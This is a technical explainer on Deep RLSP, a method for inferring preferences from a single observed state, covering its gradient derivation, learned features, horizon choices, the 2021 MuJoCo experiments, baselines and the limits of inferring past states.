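In the two-action vase example, the difference agrees with the exact gradient. The feature is again whether the vase is broken, and $\theta = 0$, so the current policy is careless half the time.

| Observed vase | $T$ | Backward count | Forward count | Difference | Exact gradient |
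|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Intact | 2 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Broken | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Broken | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

These counts are exact averages. With 200 simulated trajectories in each direction, the estimate for the intact vase would typically be off by about 0.04 when $T=1$ and 0.06 when $T=2$, so sampling noise is a minor problem here.

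As Lindner and colleagues explain, the gradient reaches zero when the forward and backward trajectories are consistent with each other, and the current reward is then likely to produce the observed state. In the apple example, the gradient reaches zero once the policy picks apples as fast as Alice seems to have picked them. In the intact vase example, it never quite reaches zero, and at $\theta=-2$ and $T=1$ it is still −0.12. The sampled version therefore needs a prior, as the exact version does.

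### The correction for luck

The exact gradient for a single trajectory has one more term. Shah and colleagues rearrange it as

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t)}_{\text{actual counts}} - \underbrace{\mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})}_{\text{expected counts}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')\big] - \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big)}_{\text{correction for luck}}$$

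Here $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is again the list of feature counts the current policy is expected to accumulate from state $s$ onwards. The correction compares the feature counts Alice could expect after each action with those she could expect from the state it actually led to. Deep RLSP drops the correction and keeps the other two terms.

The correction is zero in a deterministic environment, so omitting it has little effect on Deep RLSP in the MuJoCo simulations, which are almost deterministic. When outcomes are random, the correction averages out only over many demonstrations, so it is not guaranteed to average out for an observer with a single state.

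Suppose a careless action breaks the vase only half the time. With $T=1$ and $\theta=0$, the vase has a 25% chance of breaking. If the observer finds it intact, the exact gradient is −0.08, but the shortcut, the backward-minus-forward difference, gives −0.25 because it also credits Alice for the cases in which she was careless and the vase survived. If the vase is broken, the exact gradient is 0.25 and the shortcut gives 0.75. Over many rooms with indifferent owners, three quarters of the vases would be intact and both versions would average exactly zero, so the shortcut does not bias the estimate. But in any one room, it makes the evidence look three times as strong. With a Gaussian prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimated weight for one intact vase is −0.24 instead of −0.08.

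This error changes only the size of the update when there is one feature, but with several features it can also change the direction, because chance may affect whether a vase breaks much more than it affects where Alice is standing. In an environment where chance matters a lot, an observer with a forward model could estimate the correction by simulating several outcomes of each action, but this would require many more forward runs.

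### The full loop

Deep RLSP begins with a dataset of interactions with the environment, such as runs of a random policy, and trains the inverse environment dynamics model on it. The rest of the algorithm runs in this order:

1. **Learn the features.** A network learns to describe states with a short list of numbers. This happens once, before any reward learning.
2. **Train the policy.** Reinforcement learning finds a policy that does well under the current weights $\theta$.
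3. **Retrain the inverse policy.** It learns which actions the new policy takes just before each state.
4. **Update the weights.** The algorithm simulates backwards and forwards, takes the difference in feature counts, and moves $\theta$ a small distance in that direction.
5. **Lengthen the horizon.** If the gradient has become small enough, $T$ increases by one.

The algorithm then returns to the second step. If it retrained the policy but not the inverse policy, the backward rollouts would reflect the old agent's behavior and the forward rollouts would reflect the new agent's. Part of the gradient would then reflect how far the reward estimate had just moved.

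For the policy, Lindner and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method that adds to the reward a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus makes the resulting policy approximately Boltzmann-rational, as the derivation of the gradient requires. The match is imperfect because RLSP's exact policy depends on how many steps Alice has left, whereas soft actor-critic learns one rule for all times and discounts later rewards. A single rule can't reproduce the careful Alice of the two-step vase example, who takes more care on her first step than on her second.

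### Features without labels

In small gridworlds, the experimenters wrote the features by hand. For a simulated robot or a camera image, nobody knows in advance which features matter. Training a neural network with the gradient to output the reward directly fails when there is only one observed state, because the network can fit the evidence perfectly by giving a reward of 1 to $s_0$ and 0 to every other state. An agent with that reward would head for $s_0$ and stay there, which makes $s_0$ about as likely as it can be.

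Such a reward is useless to a robot because it does not distinguish the intact vase from the position of a chair. Once somebody moves the chair, every state the robot can easily reach may be worth 0, and the robot then has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has a milder form of this difficulty. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) calls the problem of constructing a reward fundamentally ill-posed even when the observer has data on both states and actions. An observer with one state has much less data for ruling out strange rewards, so most of the restriction on the reward has to come from the features.

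Deep RLSP therefore learns the features separately, from the states in its dataset, with a *variational autoencoder*. An encoder network compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the state from that list. Training favors accurate reconstruction and keeps the lists close to a standard bell curve, which discourages the encoder from giving every state an arbitrary code. The short list becomes $\phi(s)$, and $\theta$ contains one weight for each number in it. Learning the features this way requires no human labels, and the reward can no longer single out an arbitrary state.

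However, an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild states, which may not be what Alice cares about. Suppose the state records a broken vase as 1 and an intact one as 0, and the vase is broken in 1% of the data. An autoencoder that ignores the vase and always rebuilds it as intact adds only 0.01 to its average squared error. Ignoring a joint angle with a variance of 1 adds 1. If the list is too short for everything, the vase is among the first things the autoencoder drops, and no choice of $\theta$ can then make the reward depend on it. Rescaling the inputs would help here, but only if somebody had already recorded the vase as a separate number.

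A linear reward also needs features whose weighted sum can express the preference. Suppose the only feature of a pole on a cart is its signed angle, negative to the left and positive to the right. In the backward rollouts the pole stays near upright, so the angles average about zero. In the forward runs of an unskilled policy the pole falls left as often as right, so the angles again average about zero. The gradient is therefore close to zero, although the two agents behave completely differently. No weight on this feature could express a preference for an upright pole anyway, since any nonzero weight favours leaning to one side. The absolute value of the angle would work well, but an autoencoder might not learn such a feature, because it isn't trained to produce one.

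### Why the horizon starts at one step

At first, $\theta$ is arbitrary and the policy it produces behaves little like Alice. The inverse policy describes that same policy, so a long backward rollout would reconstruct the past of an agent unlike her. The algorithm therefore starts with $T=1$, simulating only one state backwards, a single step from a real one. It adjusts $\theta$ until the policy can account for the last step before $s_0$, then moves on to the last two steps, by which time the inverse policy should better match Alice's behavior.

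A short horizon also limits the harm from errors in the inverse environment dynamics model. The forward runs use the simulator, which makes no such errors, so a consistent error in the backward runs shows up in the gradient as if it were a preference. Suppose Alice runs at a constant 5 metres per second, and the current policy already keeps whatever speed it starts with. The gradient for speed should be zero. But if the inverse dynamics model makes each earlier state 0.1 too fast, the earliest state in a ten-step backward rollout has a speed of 6, and the speeds over its 11 states add up to 60.5. The forward run starts at 6 and stays there, for a total of 66. The resulting gradient of −5.5 pushes a correct estimate towards a preference for slowing down. With $T=1$, the same error produces a gradient of only −0.1. For a constant error per step, the false gradient grows roughly with the square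 of the horizon.

Short horizons, however, can miss evidence that takes longer to accumulate. In the standard version of Half-Cheetah, ten steps cover half a second of running. That can be enough to see how a runner moves its legs, but the vase in Alice's room is informative because it has survived for days.

Research on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning offers some indirect support for short horizons. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far ahead the observer should assume that the expert plans. They measure this with a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks the value of a reward by that proportion for every step of delay. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ plans over roughly $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Their main theorem limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert's. If the expert's true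 range is $H_0$ and the observer assumes a shorter range $\hat{H}$, the limit is

$$2R_{\max}\,\hat{H}^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat{\gamma}}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; R_{\max}\big(H_0-\hat{H}\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ is now the number of observed pairs of states and actions, $|S|$ is the number of states, and the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $|\Pi_{\hat{\gamma}}|$ counts the different policies that could be optimal for some reward when the agent plans over $\hat{H}$ steps, and Xu and colleagues prove that it rises with the range. A longer range thus gives the observer more ways to fit a few observations by accident. Going from 10 steps to 20 at least quadruples the left-hand term but takes only $10R_{\max}$ off the right-hand one. When data are scarce, the best range is therefore often shorter than the true one, and experiments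 on four tasks agreed with this.

The result does not carry over directly. Xu and colleagues had demonstrations, and their horizon is how far ahead the expert looks. In Deep RLSP, $T$ is the number of past steps to simulate, while the discount factor in soft actor-critic separately controls how far ahead the agent plans. Xu and colleagues also choose their horizon by cross-validation, fitting the reward to part of the data and keeping the horizon that best predicts the rest, which an observer with one state cannot do. An observer with ten states from the same agent could try something similar by learning from eight and checking which $T$ yields a policy that often passes near the other two.

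### Where the past begins

The exact likelihood includes $p(s_{-T})$, the probability that Alice started in a given state. Deep RLSP omits this factor and lets its backward rollouts end in whatever states the inverse models predict, so its only assumptions about starting states are those implied by the training data.

Inferring the reward without knowing the initial state gives up evidence that can be important. If an observer knows that the basket was empty this morning, two apples in it now show that somebody has been picking. Without that knowledge, a simpler but degenerate explanation is that the agent could have started in the observed state and done nothing. In that case, a backward rollout of two steps has an apple count of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A reward for leaving everything as it is produces a policy that also does nothing, so the forward count is 6 too. The gradient is then zero, and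 learning stops before the algorithm has learned anything about apples.

Suppose Alice, if idle, would certainly leave a basket of two apples as it was. If she instead picks apples into an empty basket, suppose there is a 30% chance that it holds exactly two by now. If the observer treats the two starting baskets as equally likely, the past in which Alice was idle is 3.3 times as probable as the one in which she picked apples. If 99% of baskets start the day empty and 1% start with two apples, the past in which she picked apples is 30 times as probable as the one in which she was idle.

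An observer that knows something about the starting state can use that knowledge to weight the simulated pasts. In principle, each past's weight should be the true probability of its starting state divided by the probability that the inverse models implicitly gave that state. In the apple example, where those implicit probabilities are equal, pasts that start with an empty basket would count 99 times as much as pasts that start with a full one. For a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, neither probability is easy to estimate. Also, if almost none of the 200 rollouts ends near a plausible start, a few will carry nearly all of the weight, and the gradient becomes very noisy.

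The simulated robots partly avoid the problem because a MuJoCo state includes velocities. A runner at full speed cannot have been standing still a moment earlier, so physics alone rules out the idle past. But most things in a house are at rest. Over ten short steps, nearly every object in Alice's kitchen will have stayed where it was whatever she wants, so doing nothing explains the room very well. To see her effect on the kitchen, the observer would need a much longer horizon, much longer steps, or reliable knowledge of how the room looked before.

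### What each update costs

With 200 trajectories in each direction and $T=10$, computing one gradient takes 2,000 backward steps and 2,000 forward steps. Each backward step requires one prediction from each inverse model, and each forward step requires an action from the policy and a step of the simulator. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of possible states, the factor that made the exact calculation impossible in large environments.

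Training the policy probably takes far more computation. Reinforcement learning must try many actions under the new reward and adjust large networks, and Deep RLSP repeats this for every change to $\theta$. Retraining the inverse policy adds further simulator steps and network updates. Continuing from the previous policy can save time, since a small change in $\theta$ usually calls for only a small change in behaviour. But if the training is too brief, the agent in the forward runs will still pursue the old reward. Cutting the number of trajectories from 200 to 50 would save little by comparison and would double the noise.

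Lindner and colleagues had a simulator for the forward runs, so they did not need to learn the forward dynamics. Without a simulator, the observer would also have to train a forward model, whose errors would affect the forward counts just as errors in the inverse models affect the backward counts.

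## What Deep RLSP recovered in tests

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on the gridworlds that Shah and colleagues built for RLSP, and on the simulated pendulum, cheetah and hopper. The cheetah and the hopper learned to move forward. But a much simpler method with no inverse models matched or beat Deep RLSP at running, so the running scores are weak evidence that the simulated pasts were accurate. The tasks on which the simpler method failed are more informative.

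### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

For each body, the experimenters used reinforcement learning to train an expert on the true reward. They took 1, 10 or 50 states from the expert's behaviour and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They then scored the learned policy with the true reward and compared its score with the expert's. Lindner and colleagues say the method worked "reasonably well" for the cheetah and the hopper, but that the learned policies did worse than policies trained directly on the true reward.

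Each reported score is the average of three runs with different random seeds, given with its standard error. Three runs give a very rough average. With so few, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, rather than the usual two or so. Many differences that look large in such results could therefore be due to chance.

The observed states also included velocities, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task "a little easier than it sounds". It may make the task much easier for running, since the true reward mostly rewards speed.

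The hopper's score depends heavily on whether the episode ends when it falls. For each step it stays up, the standard hopper earns roughly its forward speed plus 1. At 2 metres per second, it earns about 3,000 over a full 1,000-step episode, but only 150 if it falls after 50 steps and the episode ends there. A policy that has learned to hop forward but not to balance can therefore score close to zero.

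Ending the episode when the agent falls also affects learning, because a constant added to every state's reward can then change the agent's choices. The evidence in a single state does not determine this constant. If the inferred reward averages −1 per step, an agent that falls after ten steps gets a total of −10 and one that hops to the end gets −1,000, so the agent does best by falling over at once. If the average is +1, the agent has a reason to stay upright even if the inferred weights have nothing to do with balance.

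### Running without inverse models

The simpler method, AverageFeatures, rewards resemblance to the observed states. It uses their average features as the reward weights and trains a policy on that reward, without simulating a past. When the cheetah had to run backward and the observer had ten states, AverageFeatures scored 12,829 and Deep RLSP scored 7,917. Since the cheetah's reward is roughly its speed and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, these scores correspond to average speeds of about 13 and 8 metres per second.

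The velocities in the state probably explain much of this. If one feature is backward speed and it is high in the observed states, AverageFeatures gives it a large positive weight. The policy then runs backward as fast as it can, which earns a high true reward. This works because the experimenters chose a task in which more of a visible quantity is always better.

Deep RLSP is instead designed to match the simulated pasts, so it should stop increasing the weight on speed once the policy runs as fast as the observed runner seems to have run. If the inverse models underestimate the runner's past speed, Deep RLSP will stop too early. AverageFeatures has no stopping point, which helps when the true reward is for speed, but it would still have rewarded sprinting if the observed cheetah had preferred to jog at 3 metres per second.

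AverageFeatures failed on the pendulum, where the observed state lies in the middle of each feature's range. If the features are the cart's position, the pole's angle and their speeds, all measured from zero, a well-balanced pole might have an angle of −0.02. Using that number as a weight gives a small reward for leaning left that grows as the pole leans further, so the policy learns to tip the pole over.

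It also failed on several of the gridworlds. The vase room shows how this can happen. An intact room contains no broken vases, so a method that copies the observed features into the weights gives broken vases a weight of 0, and the robot gets no penalty for breaking the vase.

### Which tasks test the inverse models

Tasks that AverageFeatures solves can't show that the inverse models are useful. Even when AverageFeatures fails, Deep RLSP's success doesn't prove that the inverse models are useful, because Deep RLSP also subtracts the forward counts, and that subtraction could be enough to solve some tasks even with a very poor model of the past.

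An agent can start learning to balance a pendulum even with a poor model. Suppose the model just copies the observed state backwards, as if the pole had never moved. This is nearly right for a well-balanced pole, which hardly moves. If the feature is the pole's absolute angle and the observed angle is 0.01, the feature count over ten backward steps, or 11 states, is 0.11. A policy that balances badly lets the pole fall from the same starting angle, so its angles might average 0.08, for a count of 0.88. The difference of −0.77 lowers the weight on leaning, and the agent begins learning to balance.

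In the two-step vase example, the frozen past gives the exact gradient of −1.25, because an intact vase must have been intact all along. Assuming a frozen past is much like penalising any deviation from the observed state. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, such a penalty protected the vase but failed with the toy train and the apples, where the past involved change.

The table applies both shortcuts to three of their rooms, starting from a policy that is indifferent to everything.

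| What the observer finds | What the robot should do | Weights copied from the observed state | Update from a frozen past |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intact vase | Avoid breaking it | 0 on broken vases, so no protection | Lowers the weight on broken vases, which is correct |
| Two apples in a basket that started empty | Pick more apples | Positive on apples in the basket, which is correct | Lowers the weight on apples in the basket, because any picking exceeds the frozen count |
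| A running train and one battery left out of two | Use the last battery | Positive on unused batteries, which discourages using one | Raises the weight on unused batteries, which discourages using one |

The batteries are the only case where both shortcuts give the wrong sign. To get this case right, the observer must infer that there was once another battery and that Alice put it in the train. A good test of inverse models needs this structure, where Alice used up or changed one thing for the sake of another. Neither the running tasks nor the pendulum has it.

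### Balancing and jumping from a few states

Some tests used behaviours that are hard to specify as a reward. Lindner and colleagues generated these behaviours with DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied skills without being given a task. The skills included a cheetah balancing on its front leg and a cheetah jumping. They took one or a few states from each skill, ran Deep RLSP on them, and watched videos of the resulting policies.

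Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of balancing from a single state. The cheetah did not seem particularly good at balancing, and its head sometimes touched the ground, but it had learned "the broad outline of what should be done". AverageFeatures failed on both balancing and jumping. The balancing result is better evidence for the full method than the running scores, because balancing does not require making any single visible quantity as large as possible. For example, a cheetah balancing on its front leg is tilted forward, but it would land on its back if it tilted as far as it could.

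It is unclear how much the inverse models contributed. Balancing, like keeping a pole upright, involves holding nearly the same pose, so a simulated past in which nothing moved might have been enough. Jumping is harder to explain this way, because a cheetah in mid-air was on the ground shortly before, and the simulated past has to include the push that launched it.

Lindner and colleagues also trained GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) on these skills. GAIL trains a policy together with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the policy when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. GAIL had more information than Deep RLSP because it received transitions, not just isolated states. However, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, point out that GAIL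 can be difficult to apply, partly because training two networks against each other is unstable. A poor result from GAIL may therefore reflect poor tuning.

Because there was no true reward for balancing, Lindner and colleagues also tried using a discriminator to measure how closely each policy resembled the original skill. The results were inconclusive. A discriminator can rely on any consistent difference, however unimportant. If a cheetah balances perfectly but holds its back leg slightly lower than the original did, a discriminator might distinguish it from the original as easily as it would a cheetah that has fallen over.

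The experimenters could have used simpler measurements, such as the share of time that only the front foot touched the ground for balancing, and the height and number of jumps for jumping. These measurements would not fully define either skill, but they would allow a comparison between methods that doesn't depend on who watches the videos.

### Rewards that got worse with more training

Some of the inferred rewards produced good behaviour when Lindner and colleagues optimised them lightly but worse behaviour when they optimised them hard. This is a serious problem for a method meant to recover what an agent wants, because if a reward describes a preference correctly, an agent that gets better at maximising it should satisfy the preference better.

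Deep RLSP is likely to fail this way because it trains the policy only briefly between updates, and so fits the weights to a partly trained agent. Suppose the weight on forward tilt is positive, and after brief training the cheetah leans just far enough to stand on its front leg. Its feature counts now match those of the backward rollouts, so the gradient is zero and the weight stops changing. An agent trained on the same reward for ten times as long may learn to lean further and topple over, because the weight was fitted to a less skilled agent.

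Training each policy to convergence before every update would remove this mismatch but take much more compute. It would not help with states that neither the simulated pasts nor the current policy visits, because the gradient contains no information about them. A strong optimiser may find such states and exploit whatever reward the learned features give them.

The finding also affects how to read the other results, because the scores and videos show the performance of a policy learned alongside the reward. Someone who only wants to copy the behaviour can keep that policy and discard the reward. This was possible in the experiments because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the "human" and the "robot" were the same. A household robot has a different body from Alice and different work to do, so it would have to optimise the inferred reward from scratch.

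### Little has followed since 2021

No replication or direct successor of Deep RLSP appears to have been published by late 2026. Lindner and colleagues released their code, but it seems to have attracted little use. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository was created in March 2021 and last changed seven weeks later. By May 2025, it had 26 stars, six copies by other users and no open issues. These figures leave out private copies, but an actively used research codebase would normally have some open questions or bug reports.

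Research on related problems has continued, mostly using more evidence about the agent than a single state. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes reward inference as usually starting from a number of trajectories, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer that watches someone learn over time. Methods for rearranging objects, such as *ConSOR* (2023), start from a scene but don't reconstruct how it came about.

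*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest later work on the same simulated bodies. Its method, TDIL, learns from one complete expert trajectory and reached expert-level performance on five MuJoCo tasks and on a task in which a robot hand opens a door. These results can't be compared directly with Deep RLSP's 2021 scores, because a full cheetah trajectory contains 1,000 states in order, while Deep RLSP used at most 50 separate states.

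Chiang and colleagues also explain why resemblance can be a bad reward. In one of their gridworlds, the agent receives more reward the smaller its straight-line distance to the expert's states. It gets stuck in cells just above the goal, behind a barrier whose two sides look similar but are many steps apart. Straight-line distance also ignores direction. On a motorway, a car can easily reach a point ahead of it but not one the same distance behind.

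TDIL deals with this by training a network $D(s, s')$ to judge whether the agent could get from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. It then rewards the agent for entering a state from which it could reach one of the expert's states:

$$R(s_t,a_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\Big[\sum_{i} D\big(s_{t+1},\, s_i^{e}\big)\Big]$$

where $s_i^e$ are the states in the expert's trajectory. With only one observed state, the sum would have a single term, and the agent would earn a reward for entering any state that could have come just before $s_0$. The network therefore covers part of what an inverse environment dynamics model covers. It identifies possible previous states but not how likely the agent was to have been in them, so it needs no information about the agent's habits. Nobody seems to have tried it with a single state.

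### What a better test would contain

A new test should begin with tasks that the shortcuts cannot solve, such as a cheetah that prefers a moderate speed, or a physical version of the batteries room in which a simulated robot uses up some objects to keep something else running. Removing the velocities from the observed state would show how much of the original success depended on them. The test should also include objects that the agent deliberately avoided disturbing. Lindner and colleagues call Deep RLSP "very promising" for learning constraints such as not breaking a vase, but their experiments with simulated robots concentrated on imitation.

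The baselines should include AverageFeatures, the frozen past, TDIL restricted to the observed state, and a carefully tuned version of GAIL. The most useful comparison would replace the backward rollouts with the actual steps that led to the observed state, which the experimenters can record because they create that state by running an expert. If performance improves greatly, the inverse models are limiting the method. If it hardly changes, the problem lies in the features, the gradient or the policy training. The comparison would also show whether the inverse models are the reason Lindner and colleagues could not get the method to work at longer horizons.

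The learned reward also needs a separate test. *IQ-Learn* (2021), which presents a method for learning from demonstrations, compares the total reward that a method assigns to each hopper episode with the true total. With ten demonstrations, the correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for another imitation method, SQIL. Chiang and colleagues found a significant correlation for TDIL too, and suggest using the learned reward to choose which version of a policy to keep. Some earlier experiments made that choice using the true reward, which a real observer would not have.

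A high correlation covers only the episodes in the comparison, so the experimenters should also freeze the inferred reward, train new policies on it from scratch for increasing lengths of time, and plot the true score. If the score rises and then falls, the reward has the weakness that Lindner and colleagues found. Repeating this with a different body or a rearranged room would test what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call robustness, meaning that optimising the reward in a new environment still leads to the desired behaviour.

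Three seeds are too few for a method whose results vary this much. With ten seeds and the same variation between runs, the 95% confidence interval around each average would be about 3.5 times narrower.

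## How well inverse models can be learned in complex environments

Deep RLSP could usefully simulate at most ten steps into the past, which is half a second for the cheetah. An observer in Alice's house might need to go back hours or days. That would be difficult because the present may contain too little information for any model to recover the past, a learned model's errors may grow with each backward step, and a mistake about the past may lead to a mistake about what Alice wants.

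### Information the present does not contain

When many pasts lead to the same present, no amount of training data can show which of them happened. The best possible model gives a spread of pasts with the right probabilities. Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, work out how wide this spread is on average. They call inference from the present to the past *retrodiction*, and measure uncertainty as entropy, which is one bit for a choice between two equally likely possibilities and three bits for a choice between eight. Their main result is

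$$\langle S_R \rangle = \langle S_T \rangle - (S_t - S_0)$$

where $\langle S_R \rangle$ is the average uncertainty about the start for someone who has seen the end, and $\langle S_T \rangle$ is the average uncertainty about the end for someone who has seen the start. $S_0$ and $S_t$ are the uncertainties about the start and the end for someone who has seen neither.

| What happens to a toy | $S_0$ | $S_t$ | Predicting the end, $\langle S_T \rangle$ | Inferring the start, $\langle S_R \rangle$ |
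|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice finds it in one of eight places and puts it in its box | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A child takes it from the box and drops it in one of eight places | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| It moves one place left or right on a round table with eight places | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Retrodiction is harder than prediction when the possible states converge, and easier when they spread out. If the process is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time, the two are equally hard, as on the round table. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) proves a similar result for stationary processes in general, but adds that the best prediction and the best retrodiction can take different amounts of effort.

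This is a problem for inferring preferences, because an agent that pursues a goal usually makes states converge. If Alice likes a tidy room, it will look much the same by evening however untidy it was in the morning. The better she is at getting what she wants, the harder it is to infer from the final state what she did or how the room looked before.

However, the lost details don't always matter, because the gradient that updates the reward weights uses only the average feature counts of the possible pasts. If the feature is whether the toy is in its box, all eight pasts in the first row have the same count, and Alice puts the toy away in each. The observer can't tell where the toy was, but it can still tell that she wanted the toy in the box, provided it knows that the toy started somewhere else. The lost details are a problem when pasts that the observer can't distinguish have different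 feature counts.

In chaotic systems, the number of possible pasts can grow quickly with each step back. *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues, 2025) studies the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$. Each number has one successor but usually two predecessors. Starting from 0.35, three steps lead to 0.88111296, and someone who sees only that result has eight possible starting values, including 0.35, 0.65 and 0.943. Ten steps back there are 1,024 possible values, and thirty steps back there are more than a billion.

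Dingle and colleagues try to narrow the list by ranking the candidates by simplicity, since a start such as 0.35 has a much shorter description than most others. This works well for some maps and settings and fails for others. If somebody had chosen the start at random from the candidates, no method could do better than guessing. An observer in Alice's room also needs outside knowledge about which pasts are likely, and the inverse models get that knowledge from the training data.

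A non-chaotic system can be harder to retrodict than a chaotic one. Rupprecht and Vural tested the logistic map with different values in place of the 4, assuming that the observer could measure $x$ only roughly. At low values, every start ends at the same number, so the end contains no information about the start. Retrodiction worked best close to the point where the map becomes chaotic, because different starts then lead to many different ends.

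*Making sense of sensory input* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a program that infers rules from sequences of observations. The program was about as good at filling in a hidden first step as a hidden last step, except on elementary cellular automata, where it scored significantly lower on the first step. In these automata, each cell in a row switches on or off depending on its neighbours, and more than half of the possible rules wipe out all the information in the starting row in a single update.

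### One backward model for each agent

Even when the information exists, a single backward model may not be able to serve every agent. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study world models that can run backwards to find what led to an undesirable outcome. They prove that a world model with actions is reversible only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, \text{all the actions}) = p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

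Once the backward model is given the next state and the action that led to it, the other actions must add no information about the earlier state.

This condition fails for a kitchen drawer that is always open after a pull and always shut after a push. If somebody pulls the drawer and then pushes it, it must have been open in between. A backward model that receives only the push and the shut drawer cannot infer this. If pulls and pushes are equally common, the model assigns a 50% chance that the drawer was already shut before the push, so half of its simulated pasts contain a drawer that was shut immediately after a pull.

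Deep RLSP avoids this contradiction because it doesn't receive the actions in advance. It chooses the earlier state first, and the inverse policy then chooses an action that could have led there. Rosas and colleagues also show that models without outside actions, such as hidden Markov models, are always reversible. A kitchen combined with one person's fixed policy is such a model, since the policy supplies the actions. So a correct backward model exists for Alice in her kitchen, and another exists for Bob in the same kitchen, but there may not be one that works for both. The exception is an environment where the action and the next state always determine the earlier state.

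An observer with a record of actions and partial observations can infer the starting state from the whole record, even if the world model is not reversible. Rosas and colleagues call the result a retrodictive belief. An observer with a single snapshot has no such record.

### Errors that grow with each backward step

Lindner and colleagues also ran Deep RLSP with horizons of up to 30 steps, which is only a second and a half of the cheetah's running, and got worse results than with ten. The first ten steps of the backward rollouts seemed reasonable to them, but the errors became significantly bigger between ten and thirty. They think compounding error in the inverse environment dynamics model caused the worse results. This is plausible, but they judged the rollouts by eye and published no measurements of how the error grew.

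In some systems, errors grow faster backwards in time than forwards, even when the forward and backward models are equally accurate over one step. Imagine a toy car that loses 10% of its speed at each step, and suppose that both models add a new error of 0.01 metres per second at every step, always in the same direction. The forward model multiplies the speed by 0.9, which also shrinks any existing error by 10%. The backward model divides the speed by 0.9, which increases any existing error by about 11%.

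| Steps | Error of the forward model (m/s) | Error of the backward model (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 2.03 |

The forward model's error levels off at 0.1, while the backward model's error grows exponentially. A single-step test would show no difference between the two models.

Friction makes the past states of most moving things in a house harder to infer. The simulated cheetah has damped joints, so the same effect may have contributed to the poor results at 30 steps. Rupprecht and Vural find a related asymmetry in small particles jostled by heat. In a bowl-shaped energy landscape, the particles drift towards the bottom, and eventually their positions carry no information about where they started. On a hill-shaped landscape, they spread apart, and some information about the start survives indefinitely. In the chaotic logistic map, small errors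 double on average with each forward step and halve with each backward one, so a state's two possible predecessors are easy to calculate accurately but hard to choose between.

A model that outputs probabilities could represent growing uncertainty by sampling a wider range of possible pasts. Far enough back, its samples would be typical states for that agent, which would not mislead the observer but would add no information beyond the training data. Deep RLSP's dynamics model outputs a single state, so it cannot express this uncertainty, even after 30 steps.

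Keeping the horizon short also has a drawback. The cheetah that learned to balance on its front leg sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. Lindner and colleagues suspect the short horizon caused this, because ten steps of the past give little evidence of whether a behaviour is stable for longer. Retraining the dynamics model and the features during reward learning did not solve the problem.

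### When a model invents a repair

An error in a simulated past matters only if it changes the inferred reward. In the one-step example with an intact vase and an apparently indifferent Alice ($\theta = 0$), the correct gradient is −0.5, which is the backward count of 0 minus the average forward count of 0.5.

Now suppose the inverse environment dynamics model wrongly predicts, with probability 0.2, that the vase was broken one step earlier. The backward count for such a past is 1, because the vase was broken and then whole. The forward run starts with a broken vase, which the simulator cannot mend, so its count is 2. The difference is −1, and the average over all the pasts is

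$$0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

The gradient has moved further from zero because the invented repair makes it look as if Alice made an effort to mend a vase, which someone indifferent to vases would be unlikely to do.

With longer horizons, the model has more chances to simulate a repair that never happened. The table assumes that the error is 20% at every backward step and that a vase broken in a simulated past was also broken at every earlier step. The final estimates use a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1, as before.

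| Horizon | Correct gradient at θ = 0 | Gradient with invented repairs | Correct final estimate of θ | Final estimate with invented repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.32 | −0.73 | −0.91 |
| 10 | −9.00 | −4.36 | −1.16 | −3.39 |

At ten steps, the invented repairs roughly halve the first gradient, because a vase that stayed intact through ten chances to break is stronger evidence of care than one that somebody mended. But they still make the final estimate almost three times as large. As the estimate becomes more negative, the policy breaks the vase less often in forward runs that start with it intact, so the correct gradient shrinks towards zero. The part that comes from the invented repairs doesn't shrink, because no policy can learn to mend the vase, and only the prior stops the estimate from falling further.

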